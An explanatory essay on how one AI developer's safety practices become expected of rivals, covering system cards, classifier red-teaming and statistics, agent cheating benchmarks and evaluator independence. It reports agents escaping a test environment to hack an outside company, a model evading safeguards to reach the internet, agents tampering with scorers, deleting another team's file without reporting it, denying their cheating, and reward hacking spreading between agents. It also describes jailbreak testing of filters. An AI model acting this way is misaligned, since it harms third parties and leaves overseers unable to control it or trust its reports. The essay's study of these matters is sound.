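# When one AI developer's safety achievement becomes the standard expected of its competitors

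## What it means for one company's safety practice to become the standard

A demonstrated standard is a level of safety that one AI developer has shown to be achievable and that people then expect other developers to reach, even if no law requires it. On 30 November 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked, "will anyone else do the same?" Whether Anthropic's rivals should be expected to do so depends on what the company has actually shown and on whether they could do the same.

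### The companies and their safety documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The United States has only a few. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives a rough list of them by naming the companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Elon Musk's company, which also does business as SpaceXAI). China's frontier developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot.

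A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk, such as a filter that catches dangerous requests or stronger protection against theft of a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. Frontier developers describe their mitigations in two kinds of document. The first is a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. In most of them, the company names a threshold, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. It commits to testing its models against that threshold and applying particular mitigations once a model reaches it. The second kind of document is a model report, which the companies call a system card or model card.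 It describes what a single model can do, how the developer tested it for dangers, and what the tests found.

Outsiders have a stake in these choices because the people a model harms are often neither its maker nor its customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that lets someone create intimate images of another person without their consent. Economists call this a market failure because the victim suffers the harm and the product's price reflects none of it.

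The same gap exists for larger harms. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His account calls for some caution because he runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he also admits to similar, milder incidents at his own company.

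A company that spends heavily on preventing such harm pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. Bengio and colleagues add that a developer which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. If developers gain by spending less on safety than their rivals, practices worsen in a race to the bottom. Amodei says Anthropic aims for a race to the top, in which developers gain by being safer than their rivals and practices improve.

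### Four conditions

One company's practice becomes a standard for the others when four things are true at once:

- a developer has achieved something;
- other people can see evidence of it;
- other developers could do the same;
- someone with influence expects them to.

Until a developer achieves a safety goal, its competitors have no result to match. Suppose a developer promises that its next model will refuse every request for help with nerve agents. A journalist can ask its rivals whether they will do the same, but the developer might fail to meet its target, or the finished model might refuse to help chemistry students as well as poisoners.

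A company can make a real safety advance without giving others evidence of it. Suppose it builds a filter that stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests but keeps its measurements private. Outsiders cannot check whether the filter works that well, and engineers at other companies do not know what figure to aim for or which requests counted as dangerous.

Feasibility is harder to define. A developer might have forty customers, all laboratories whose staff it has met in person, and no recorded misuse. A company with several hundred million anonymous users could not copy that arrangement without becoming a different business, and few people would blame it for not trying. But "could do the same" may mean at little cost, at substantial cost, or at any cost short of closing down. Rivals have reason to prefer the least demanding reading, and campaigners the most demanding. A rival might also reach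 the same level of safety by another method, and it would be odd to fault it for that.

Finally, imagine that a developer publishes a cheap way to detect tampering with model weights, with code and results. Its rivals read the paper and do nothing. No customer, insurer, regulator or journalist asks them about it, and their own staff do not complain. The method is good practice and everybody in the field knows of it, yet a company that ignores it loses nothing. Influence here means the power to make companies that ignore a practice lose sales, recruits or reputation, or face legal trouble.

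All four conditions more or less held in the summer of 2025, when xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card. Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that leading developers typically published one with each frontier model. The practice existed, anyone could read the results, and very different kinds of companies had managed it. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as developers that customarily publish such cards. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's omission "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, so outsiders had no evidence to judge.

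xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. The timing fits the view that criticism moved the company, though xAI may have planned a late card all along. Nor did the critics have to rely on the example of rivals alone. As Nolan points out, xAI had signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that included openness about its risk assessments, so critics could also accuse it of breaking its word. Two of the loudest critics, moreover, worked for its competitors.

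Later model cards raise the question of what counts as following the same practice. In its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI reports a test of whether the model refuses requests that violate its safety policy. In the card for Grok 4.5, xAI states that the document's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. A reader who checked only that a card existed would miss this difference in emphasis.

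Anthropic's six-week delay meets the conditions less well. Rivals plainly could do something similar. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Journalists and Amodei also expect rivals to do so, to some degree. But the delay only gives Anthropic time to make a model safer, and nobody can yet say whether it will lead to that result. So far, the public evidence for it is largely Amodei's own essay.

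### Tests, laws, agreements and announcements

People sometimes call a demonstrated standard a "safety benchmark", which is confusing because AI researchers use "benchmark" to mean a set of tasks or questions that measures a model's behaviour. A clearer term for such a set is "safety test". The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, contains many safety tests. One measures how often a single attempt at a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, extracts help with chemical weapons. The rate is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are evidence of an achievement, but whether Google ought to match OpenAI's rate depends on what OpenAI did to reach it, what matching it would cost Google, and whether anyone with influence pushes for it.

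A legal minimum binds companies whether or not any of them has already met it, and the state can punish those that fall short. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a safety framework. Companies had begun publishing such documents voluntarily in 2023, according to METR. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) now states that it complies with the California act. So a practice that one company starts voluntarily can become a legal duty for its competitors too. The law may still require much less than the most careful company does, since two frameworks can both satisfy it and set very different thresholds.

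When companies negotiate a standard jointly, none of them has to go first. The current American example is the White House accord of September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, within a framework that remains self-regulatory. The accord set no dates, but according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because any company could have declined to sign, the terms of such a deal tend to settle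 near what the least willing signatory will accept, whereas a demonstrated standard starts from what the most careful company has managed.

An announced safety practice is easy to mistake for one already in place. In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Within days more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter saying that all frontier companies should adopt the practice. Influential people were thus expecting it while there was still little to inspect. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in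 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged the access well short of what Altman had promised.

### Best practice, typical practice and the floor

Marks accused xAI of breaking with "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". The phrase combines best practice and typical practice, which can change independently. Best practice is what the most careful developer does, while typical practice is what a developer in the middle of the field does. System cards were already typical by 2025, although Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing their cards. The safety floor is the lowest level of safety that any developer maintains or that the rules allow.

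Take five invented developers and a safety test of 100 dangerous requests. The scores are the number of requests that each company's model refuses.

| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 88 |
| D | 55 | 55 | 85 |
| E | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Best** | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| **Typical (the middle score)** | 60 | 60 | 88 |
| **Floor** | 30 | 30 | 30 |

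In the second year A finds a better method and B improves a little. The best score rises by 15 points and the average of the five rises from 59 to 63, although the other three companies have changed nothing. In the third year A's result serves as a demonstrated standard. B, C and D come close to it and the middle score rises to 88, but E's model still complies with 70 of every 100 requests.

How much E matters depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the developer and will choose E, so the other four developers' progress may do little to prevent deliberate misuse. Accidents in ordinary use mostly affect users of the most popular models. If nine people in ten use A's model, A's improvement protects most of the public from these accidents, whatever E does.

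The table shows the floor that the companies actually maintain, but the rules may allow a lower one. If no law applies, E could let its score fall to 10 next year without breaking any rule. A law that required a score of 50 would force E to improve even if A had never found its better method.

AI models differ widely in how often they cheat at ordinary tasks. In Gray Swan's test of AI agents, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan puts Gemini 4 Neon, another Google DeepMind model, at 8.0% on the same test. A single company can therefore be fairly close to the best practice with one model and at the very bottom with another, so anyone comparing developers has to decide which of their models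 to count.

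## What a developer must show before others can be held to its result

If a developer reports only that its filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, its rivals don't know what they have to match. The figure doesn't show whether the requests concerned nerve agents or shoplifting, whether professional attackers or students sent them, or how many harmless requests, such as chemistry homework questions, the filter also blocks.

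Before anyone can fairly hold competitors to a developer's result, the developer must state the threat, meaning who might use the model to do what harm. It must report a measured result and the conditions of the test: which model, which attackers, how much time they had and what counted as a failure. It must also disclose the safeguard's drawbacks, because a competitor can reasonably decline to copy a filter that ruins its product. Someone who gains nothing from a good score should check the work. A company may adopt a safeguard for its own use on much weaker evidence, even a hunch, but a critic who calls a competitor reckless for lacking it needs evidence the competitor can inspect.

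### Outcomes and processes

An outcome standard sets how well a safeguard must work, for example that no more than one attack in a thousand may succeed, while a process standard sets what people must do, including who reviews a model, when, and with what information.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework since 8 July, consists largely of procedures. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the dangers of its current models and its mitigations. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and then send it to the board. At least 200 employees see the final text without redactions. Anthropic must get outside review when a report covers models able to automate AI research and the company has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its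 conclusions. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic could therefore pass that check even if anyone could persuade its model to help with a weapon, as long as the required people had read and approved a report on the model.

Process duties are easy to verify, often from dates and names alone, and a rival can copy them whatever its technology. Outcome standards are closer to what the public cares about, and they let a rival reach the same level by another method. But an outcome figure is only as reliable as the test that produced it. Attackers also learn, so a failure rate measured in January may be out of date by June unless a process duty requires the developer to measure it again.

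### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are unusually well documented. They are models that sort requests and answers into harmful and harmless, and block the harmful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they call a constitution. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. They had a language model write example questions and answers of both kinds, then trained two classifiers on them. One screens the user's request, and the other scores the model's answer as it is being written and cuts it off if it becomes dangerous.

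The threat is a person without expertise who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This person needs detailed and correct help at nearly every step and cannot recognise a wrong answer. The researchers therefore focused on universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on the great majority of questions in a field. On this view, a trick that extracts one answer in ten matters much less.

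Sharma and colleagues tested the filter by inviting 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 took an active part. Each participant tried to get answers to ten dangerous questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. A language model graded the answers, and the filter was counted as having failed if an answer had at least half the detail that a version of the model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

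None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and only nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining all of their reports. To relate this to real harm, the researchers imagined a weapon that takes many steps and an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If there are ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers for all of them about 0.6% of the time. The researchers offer this scenario only as an illustration, and they acknowledge that their grading method did not reliably distinguish harmless knowledge from usable instructions.

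The prototype provided this protection but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Few companies would run such a filter, and critics could not reasonably fault them for declining.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computing, with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and it increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, refusals came to about 1.74% of traffic. The chemical-weapons version blocked 95% of a set of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without it, but the attacks were automated, and no paid human attackers had tried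 to break it.

At the start of 2025, Anthropic had one system that a large group of determined people had failed to break and another that it could afford to run. A rival could fairly have asked which one it was supposed to match.

### The successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) closed most of that gap by testing a single system with low compute overhead against human attackers and then measuring its refusals on real traffic. Their final design first checks the internal activity of the model writing the answer. The model already computes this activity, so checking it adds almost no compute. The check sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, which examines the request and the answer together, and the system combines the two scores.

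The researchers, all at Anthropic, compared four designs. They counted a high-risk failure whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
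| Older: separate filters for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter first, larger filter second | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final design | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final design, and none found a universal jailbreak. If the older design cost about as much to run as the 2025 version, the final one adds somewhat less than 1% to the cost of running the model, so competitors can hardly object to the expense.

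The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. But when they measured the older design themselves, it refused 0.073% of requests, and two of the other designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes requests that the filter was right to refuse, so the share it wrongly refuses must be lower.

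The researchers also changed the questions and the reward system partway through the series. A claim that nobody broke a system depends on who tried to break it. Paid participants found no universal jailbreaks in the third design in the table, but expert attackers from outside the reward programme found some after substantial effort.

### How much a clean test can prove

A low failure rate can also be due to luck. Suppose a developer runs a test 100 times and sees no failures. A model that fails in 3% of runs would still pass all 100 just under 5% of the time (0.97^100). At the usual 95% confidence level, the clean test therefore rules out failure rates above about 3% but not lower ones, and a 3% rate would mean 30,000 failures in a million requests.

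As a rule of thumb, a model that never fails in testing could still have a failure rate as high as three divided by the number of runs. To show that a model fails less than once in a thousand runs, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The same reasoning applies to the table above. A design with the older one's failure rate would average between three and four high-risk failures in 198,000 attempts, and by chance would have one or none about one time in nine. The final design is therefore probably stronger than the older one, but the evidence is weaker than the large number of attempts suggests. There is no evidence of a difference between the final design and the second or third.

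These calculations assume that the runs are independent. With human attackers they are not, because one skilled person may make hundreds of attempts and learn from each. Real attackers will also look for the weakest point, which a random sample of requests would mostly miss.

### The first classifiers as a minimum

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic makes its earlier result a minimum for itself. For models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons, it promises "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It also promises access controls for trusted users exempt from the filter, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security measures against theft.

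"At least as robust" does not specify a number, and the choice of number matters. The prototype that refused 44% of traffic withstood thousands of hours of attack. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design, which they call the last generation, people found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. If the minimum is a system of that kind, Anthropic could return to a filter its own researchers know how to improve on and still keep its word. Anthropic also says it expects to do better but cannot guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting.

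This minimum binds only Anthropic. The company promises to match competitors whose mitigations are better than its own, but otherwise it only makes recommendations to the rest of the industry. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its products and model weights will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer could satisfy this without any classifier. Anthropic also concedes that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like, so a rival could present a weak argument as a strong one.

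OpenAI has published a comparable protection. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology and, if it does, passes it to a second classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's design is similar, although its first stage looks for jailbreak attempts rather than a particular subject. The resemblance suggests that more than one developer can build a layered filter, but it does not establish that the two filters work equally well.

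Gray Swan provides results on a common test instead. It runs similar tests for chemical and biological weapons, each covering 54 models. The success rate per attempt on the biological test is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are thousands of times higher than Anthropic's five failures per million attempts. But Gray Swan counts a break within one attempt, while Cunningham and colleagues counted only methods that worked on most of a set of questions, so the gap does not show that Anthropic's filter is thousands of times better. To compare the companies, someone would have to put all of their models through one test with one definition of failure.

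### Comparing companies on one test

Gray Swan tracks cheating in 20 AI models, with rates ranging from 0.8% for the best model to 62.8% for the worst. According to InternetUA, the company hopes its tracker will help developers set shared safety standards. The gap between the best and worst models looks like an obvious place to start.

The test concerns agents doing ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

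There are 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, that would make 125 runs. But Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a failure rate of 4.1%, which 125 runs cannot produce, since five failures would give 4.0% and six would give 4.8%. At least some scenarios must therefore have several variants, which makes the number of runs higher, though still small enough to leave wide margins of error. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is just above that range, so a buyer should not rely much on the difference between those two models. Sampling error cannot explain the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8% or Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

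Each model's score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so agents that behave very differently can both average 4%. One agent might cheat every time in a single scenario and never in the others, which gives its developer a specific fault to fix. Another might cheat once in every 25 runs of each scenario, so its customers can't predict when it will cheat. Gray Swan publishes results by environment, which helps readers tell these cases apart.

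Developers could tune their models to the test to some extent. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data, but a developer could build similar tasks from the published descriptions and train on those. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal notes, and if these resemble the public test, customers have a better chance to prepare for it than other companies do. Such tuning is harmless if the model stops cheating everywhere, but misleads the public if the model stops only on tasks that resemble Gray Swan's.

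Models cheat on other kinds of task too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that cheating also distorts tests of ability, because a model may seem to have solved a hard problem when it has only exploited the test.

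Small details of wording can change the result of such a test. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to show its own ability at chess. In all 20 runs, the model used a chess program available on the computer and never disclosed this. Hoang then added a definition specifying that "your own ability" meant the model's own reasoning, and in five further runs the model never used the program. Five runs alone are compatible with a true rate of up to 45%, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is too large for chance. The first 20 runs may therefore have shown either dishonesty or a reasonable reading of a vague instruction.

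A developer whose model scores well on solitary tasks has not shown that a team of agents built on it will behave, and many customers now use agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

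### Checks by rivals and outsiders

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* explains that each company gave the other temporary access with relaxed security filters. Each then ran its own tests, many of them long simulated conversations in which the model faced a difficult or high-stakes choice. In remarks quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that such comparisons are useful because there are too many possible scenarios for any one team to explore.

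The testers found no model that seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, behaved better overall than Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious, but often flattered users and sometimes went along with their delusions.

Neither company's models were clearly better on factual questions in the comparison. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* reports that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions when they were unsure, while o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and made up more answers. Anyone turning one company's result into a standard would first have to decide how to weigh refusals against correct answers.

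Rivals have the skills to test each other's models and a motive to look hard for faults. They also have commercial reasons to disagree, and Anthropic soon withdrew OpenAI's access after a dispute over its terms of use. Because the companies had relaxed their filters for the tests, the results apply to the underlying models and are weak evidence of how well the filtered products resist attack.

Outside evaluators can keep checking after competitors quarrel, and they can examine evidence that a developer will not publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has begun to embed a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes making such work precise by having evaluators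 try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. For instance, if a company claimed that its filter refuses one legitimate request in 2,000, evaluators could count those refusals in the logs.

The value of such a check depends on whether the checker is free to report bad news. In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers and take no payment that depends on what they find. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's more detailed rules are far too weak. He says they overlook an evaluator's recent employment at the company and any pending job offer, and that no rule removes the fear of not being invited back after a harsh report.

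Some evaluators disclose financial ties to AI developers or their employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* records that in 2025 the non-profit received 32% of its revenue as donations from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. None came from the companies themselves, and the donors attached no conditions. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it is also developing 12 more tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

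Publishing the test makes the tester's independence less important. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, observes that human inspectors and AI judges are both unreliable at spotting cheats, so he plants loopholes in the tasks that let a program detect when an agent uses one. He has released all the tasks and the records of what the agents did. Anyone who distrusts his figures can repeat the measurement, which Gray Swan's private tasks do not allow. But a developer can also train its next model on everything he has released.

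## Why competitors follow, and when they do not

Once a developer has shown that a safeguard works and what it costs, its competitors know what they would have to match, but they may see no reason to spend the money. Amodei thinks the market often gives them one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay in which he announced Anthropic's six-week delay, he describes the race to the top as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and then using "market-like forces" to bring the rest of the industry along. He does not mean that careful companies should hurry to build safe AI before careless ones build something worse.

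Amodei compares these forces to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Nobody directs them, and they work through many small choices by job candidates, customers and journalists, which is why he thinks people underestimate them. He says they counteract the race to the bottom.

### How the pressure reaches a competitor

Publishing a safety method saves other companies the expense of inventing it themselves, provided their engineers notice it, but puts no pressure on a company that ignores the paper. Copying is also hard to trace. OpenAI's and Anthropic's layered filters resemble each other, but two teams facing similar computing costs could have arrived at that design independently.

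Amodei is most specific about recruitment. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. Whenever such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He reports that other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them this.

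For this to work, a candidate has to know that one company has the practice and another lacks it, and somebody with authority at the rejected company has to hear about it. That company loses a researcher who may be hard to replace. Amodei is well placed to know what his recruits tell him, but he sees his rivals' decisions only from outside, and Anthropic benefits if people believe that its good conduct improves the whole industry. He also does not say what X is or which companies changed, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

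Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but doubts that the message rivals receive is accurate. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, which gives them a reason to praise X. If they repeat the praise elsewhere, other companies may overestimate how much X matters to recruits in general. A survey of people who held several offers would be better evidence, especially if it also covered pay and colleagues.

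Staff can also put pressure on a company by leaving it. On 9 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the post went viral and that public attention to AI risk surged, helped by chief executives who were calling for a slowdown. His resignation is weaker evidence for the race to the top, because he left the company that was meant to be setting the example, and his stated reason was not that a rival had better practices.

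Amodei says a similar dynamic "sometimes" exists for customers. For that to work, a buyer would have to see the difference between two products before signing a contract, so that the lagging company loses the sale. Buyers have the most reason to care about faults that harm them directly. A business that uses an AI agent suffers when the agent deletes an employee's files, whereas a filter against biological weapons mostly protects people outside the business.

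Even Anthropic's critics lend some support to the idea that safety has commercial value. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter of November 2026, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". If the accusation is right, a reputation for safety brings in money and staff. But a company might then build that reputation faster than it improves its safety practices, and a rival could respond with better advertising.

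Journalists need a difference they can explain in a sentence, such as a missing document, and the company that lags loses reputation and perhaps the goodwill of officials. xAI's late model card for Grok 4 at least fits this pattern, so Amodei's word is not the only evidence for it. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's severance agreements contained clauses that stopped departing staff from criticising the company, and Anthropic backed off only after a public outcry over similar clauses at OpenAI. If that account is accurate, Anthropic changed because a rival got bad publicity, without anyone having set a good example.

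Companies can also win favourable coverage by talking about safety. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports the view of analysts and former government evaluators that both companies appeared to be seeking public favour with their warnings, and to be setting the terms of their own safety protocols.

Competitors also follow each other in loosening restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, reports that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed course and joined xAI and Mistral, a French developer, in seeking defence partnerships. A company that kept its ban would have lost the contracts to its rivals.

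### When matching pays

A simple rule covers most of these cases. A rival matches a practice when the cost of doing so is lower than the loss it would suffer from being seen to lag, multiplied by the chance that anyone notices:

cost < loss × chance of notice

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million, and a company known to lack it would lose $50 million in sales and recruits. If the chance that others notice it is missing is 30%, the expected loss from doing nothing is $15 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so adopting it does not pay. At 80%, the expected loss is $40 million and adopting it does pay. The company breaks even at 40%, where the expected loss equals the cost of the safeguard.

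Amodei's channels affect different parts of this calculation. Publishing a practice lowers the cost of adopting it. Recruits who explain why they declined an offer make the practice's absence more likely to be noticed, at least inside the company they turned down. How much that company loses depends on how many recruits and customers care. Publicity may never be enough to spread an expensive practice. If delaying a model by six weeks would cost a rival $200 million in revenue, it will not wait just to avoid losing $50 million, even if that loss is certain.

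A rival can also imitate the practice without doing the real work. Suppose it can publish a document that resembles a thorough safety report for $2 million, with a 10% chance that someone exposes the difference, which would cost it $50 million. Its expected cost is $2 million plus a tenth of $50 million, or $7 million, well below the $20 million for the real thing. The rival's choice therefore depends on how likely someone is to notice poor work. Anyone can see that a report is missing, but it takes expertise to judge whether a report's tests were any good.

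The loss from lagging also depends on how many other companies have adopted the practice. Suppose adoption costs $20 million and a laggard always has an 80% chance of being noticed. If only one company has adopted the practice, a laggard that is noticed loses $15 million, because most of the industry looks equally bad. If all the others have adopted it, the last one loses $50 million. The first follower will therefore refuse to spend $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $12 million, while the last will spend it to avoid an expected loss of $40 million. An industry can thus get stuck with a single careful company, even though no company would want to drop the practice if all of them had it. A joint agreement to adopt the practice could solve this problem.

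The rule leaves out some reasons to match a competitor's safeguard. The safeguard may prevent accidents or lawsuits that would cost more than it does, and some executives will pay for it because they think it is right. Companies also have to guess how likely people are to notice, and they may guess badly.

### What carmakers did when the ratings changed

Public ratings should make a safety achievement more likely to be noticed, and cars have been rated for much longer than AI has. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, crashes new cars and publishes how well they protect the people inside. In 2012 it introduced a harder test, called the small overlap test, in which a car travelling at 64 km/h (40 mph) hits a barrier with only a quarter of its front width. This kind of crash happens when a car clips a tree or an oncoming car. The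 test was meant to inform consumers, so a car that did poorly could still be sold.

Brethwaite, Zuby and Nolan (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, studied the response two years later. Thirteen carmakers had already redesigned models to do better. The researchers first examined what the companies had changed, then how the changes affected the crash dummies and restraints such as seat belts. For eight models, they could compare crashes from before and after the redesign.

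Carmakers used three strategies, and some combined them. They strengthened the compartment around the occupants, added structures behind the wings to absorb energy, or added parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways. Each strategy changed how the car moved during the crash, and therefore what the belts and airbags had to do.

Comparing a model with its own earlier version is a good way to isolate the effect of a redesign. It cannot show how the rest of the market behaved, because the researchers chose models whose makers had already acted. But the response was broad, with the institute counting 97 models with structural changes by 2016. Three-quarters of them then earned its top rating, "good".

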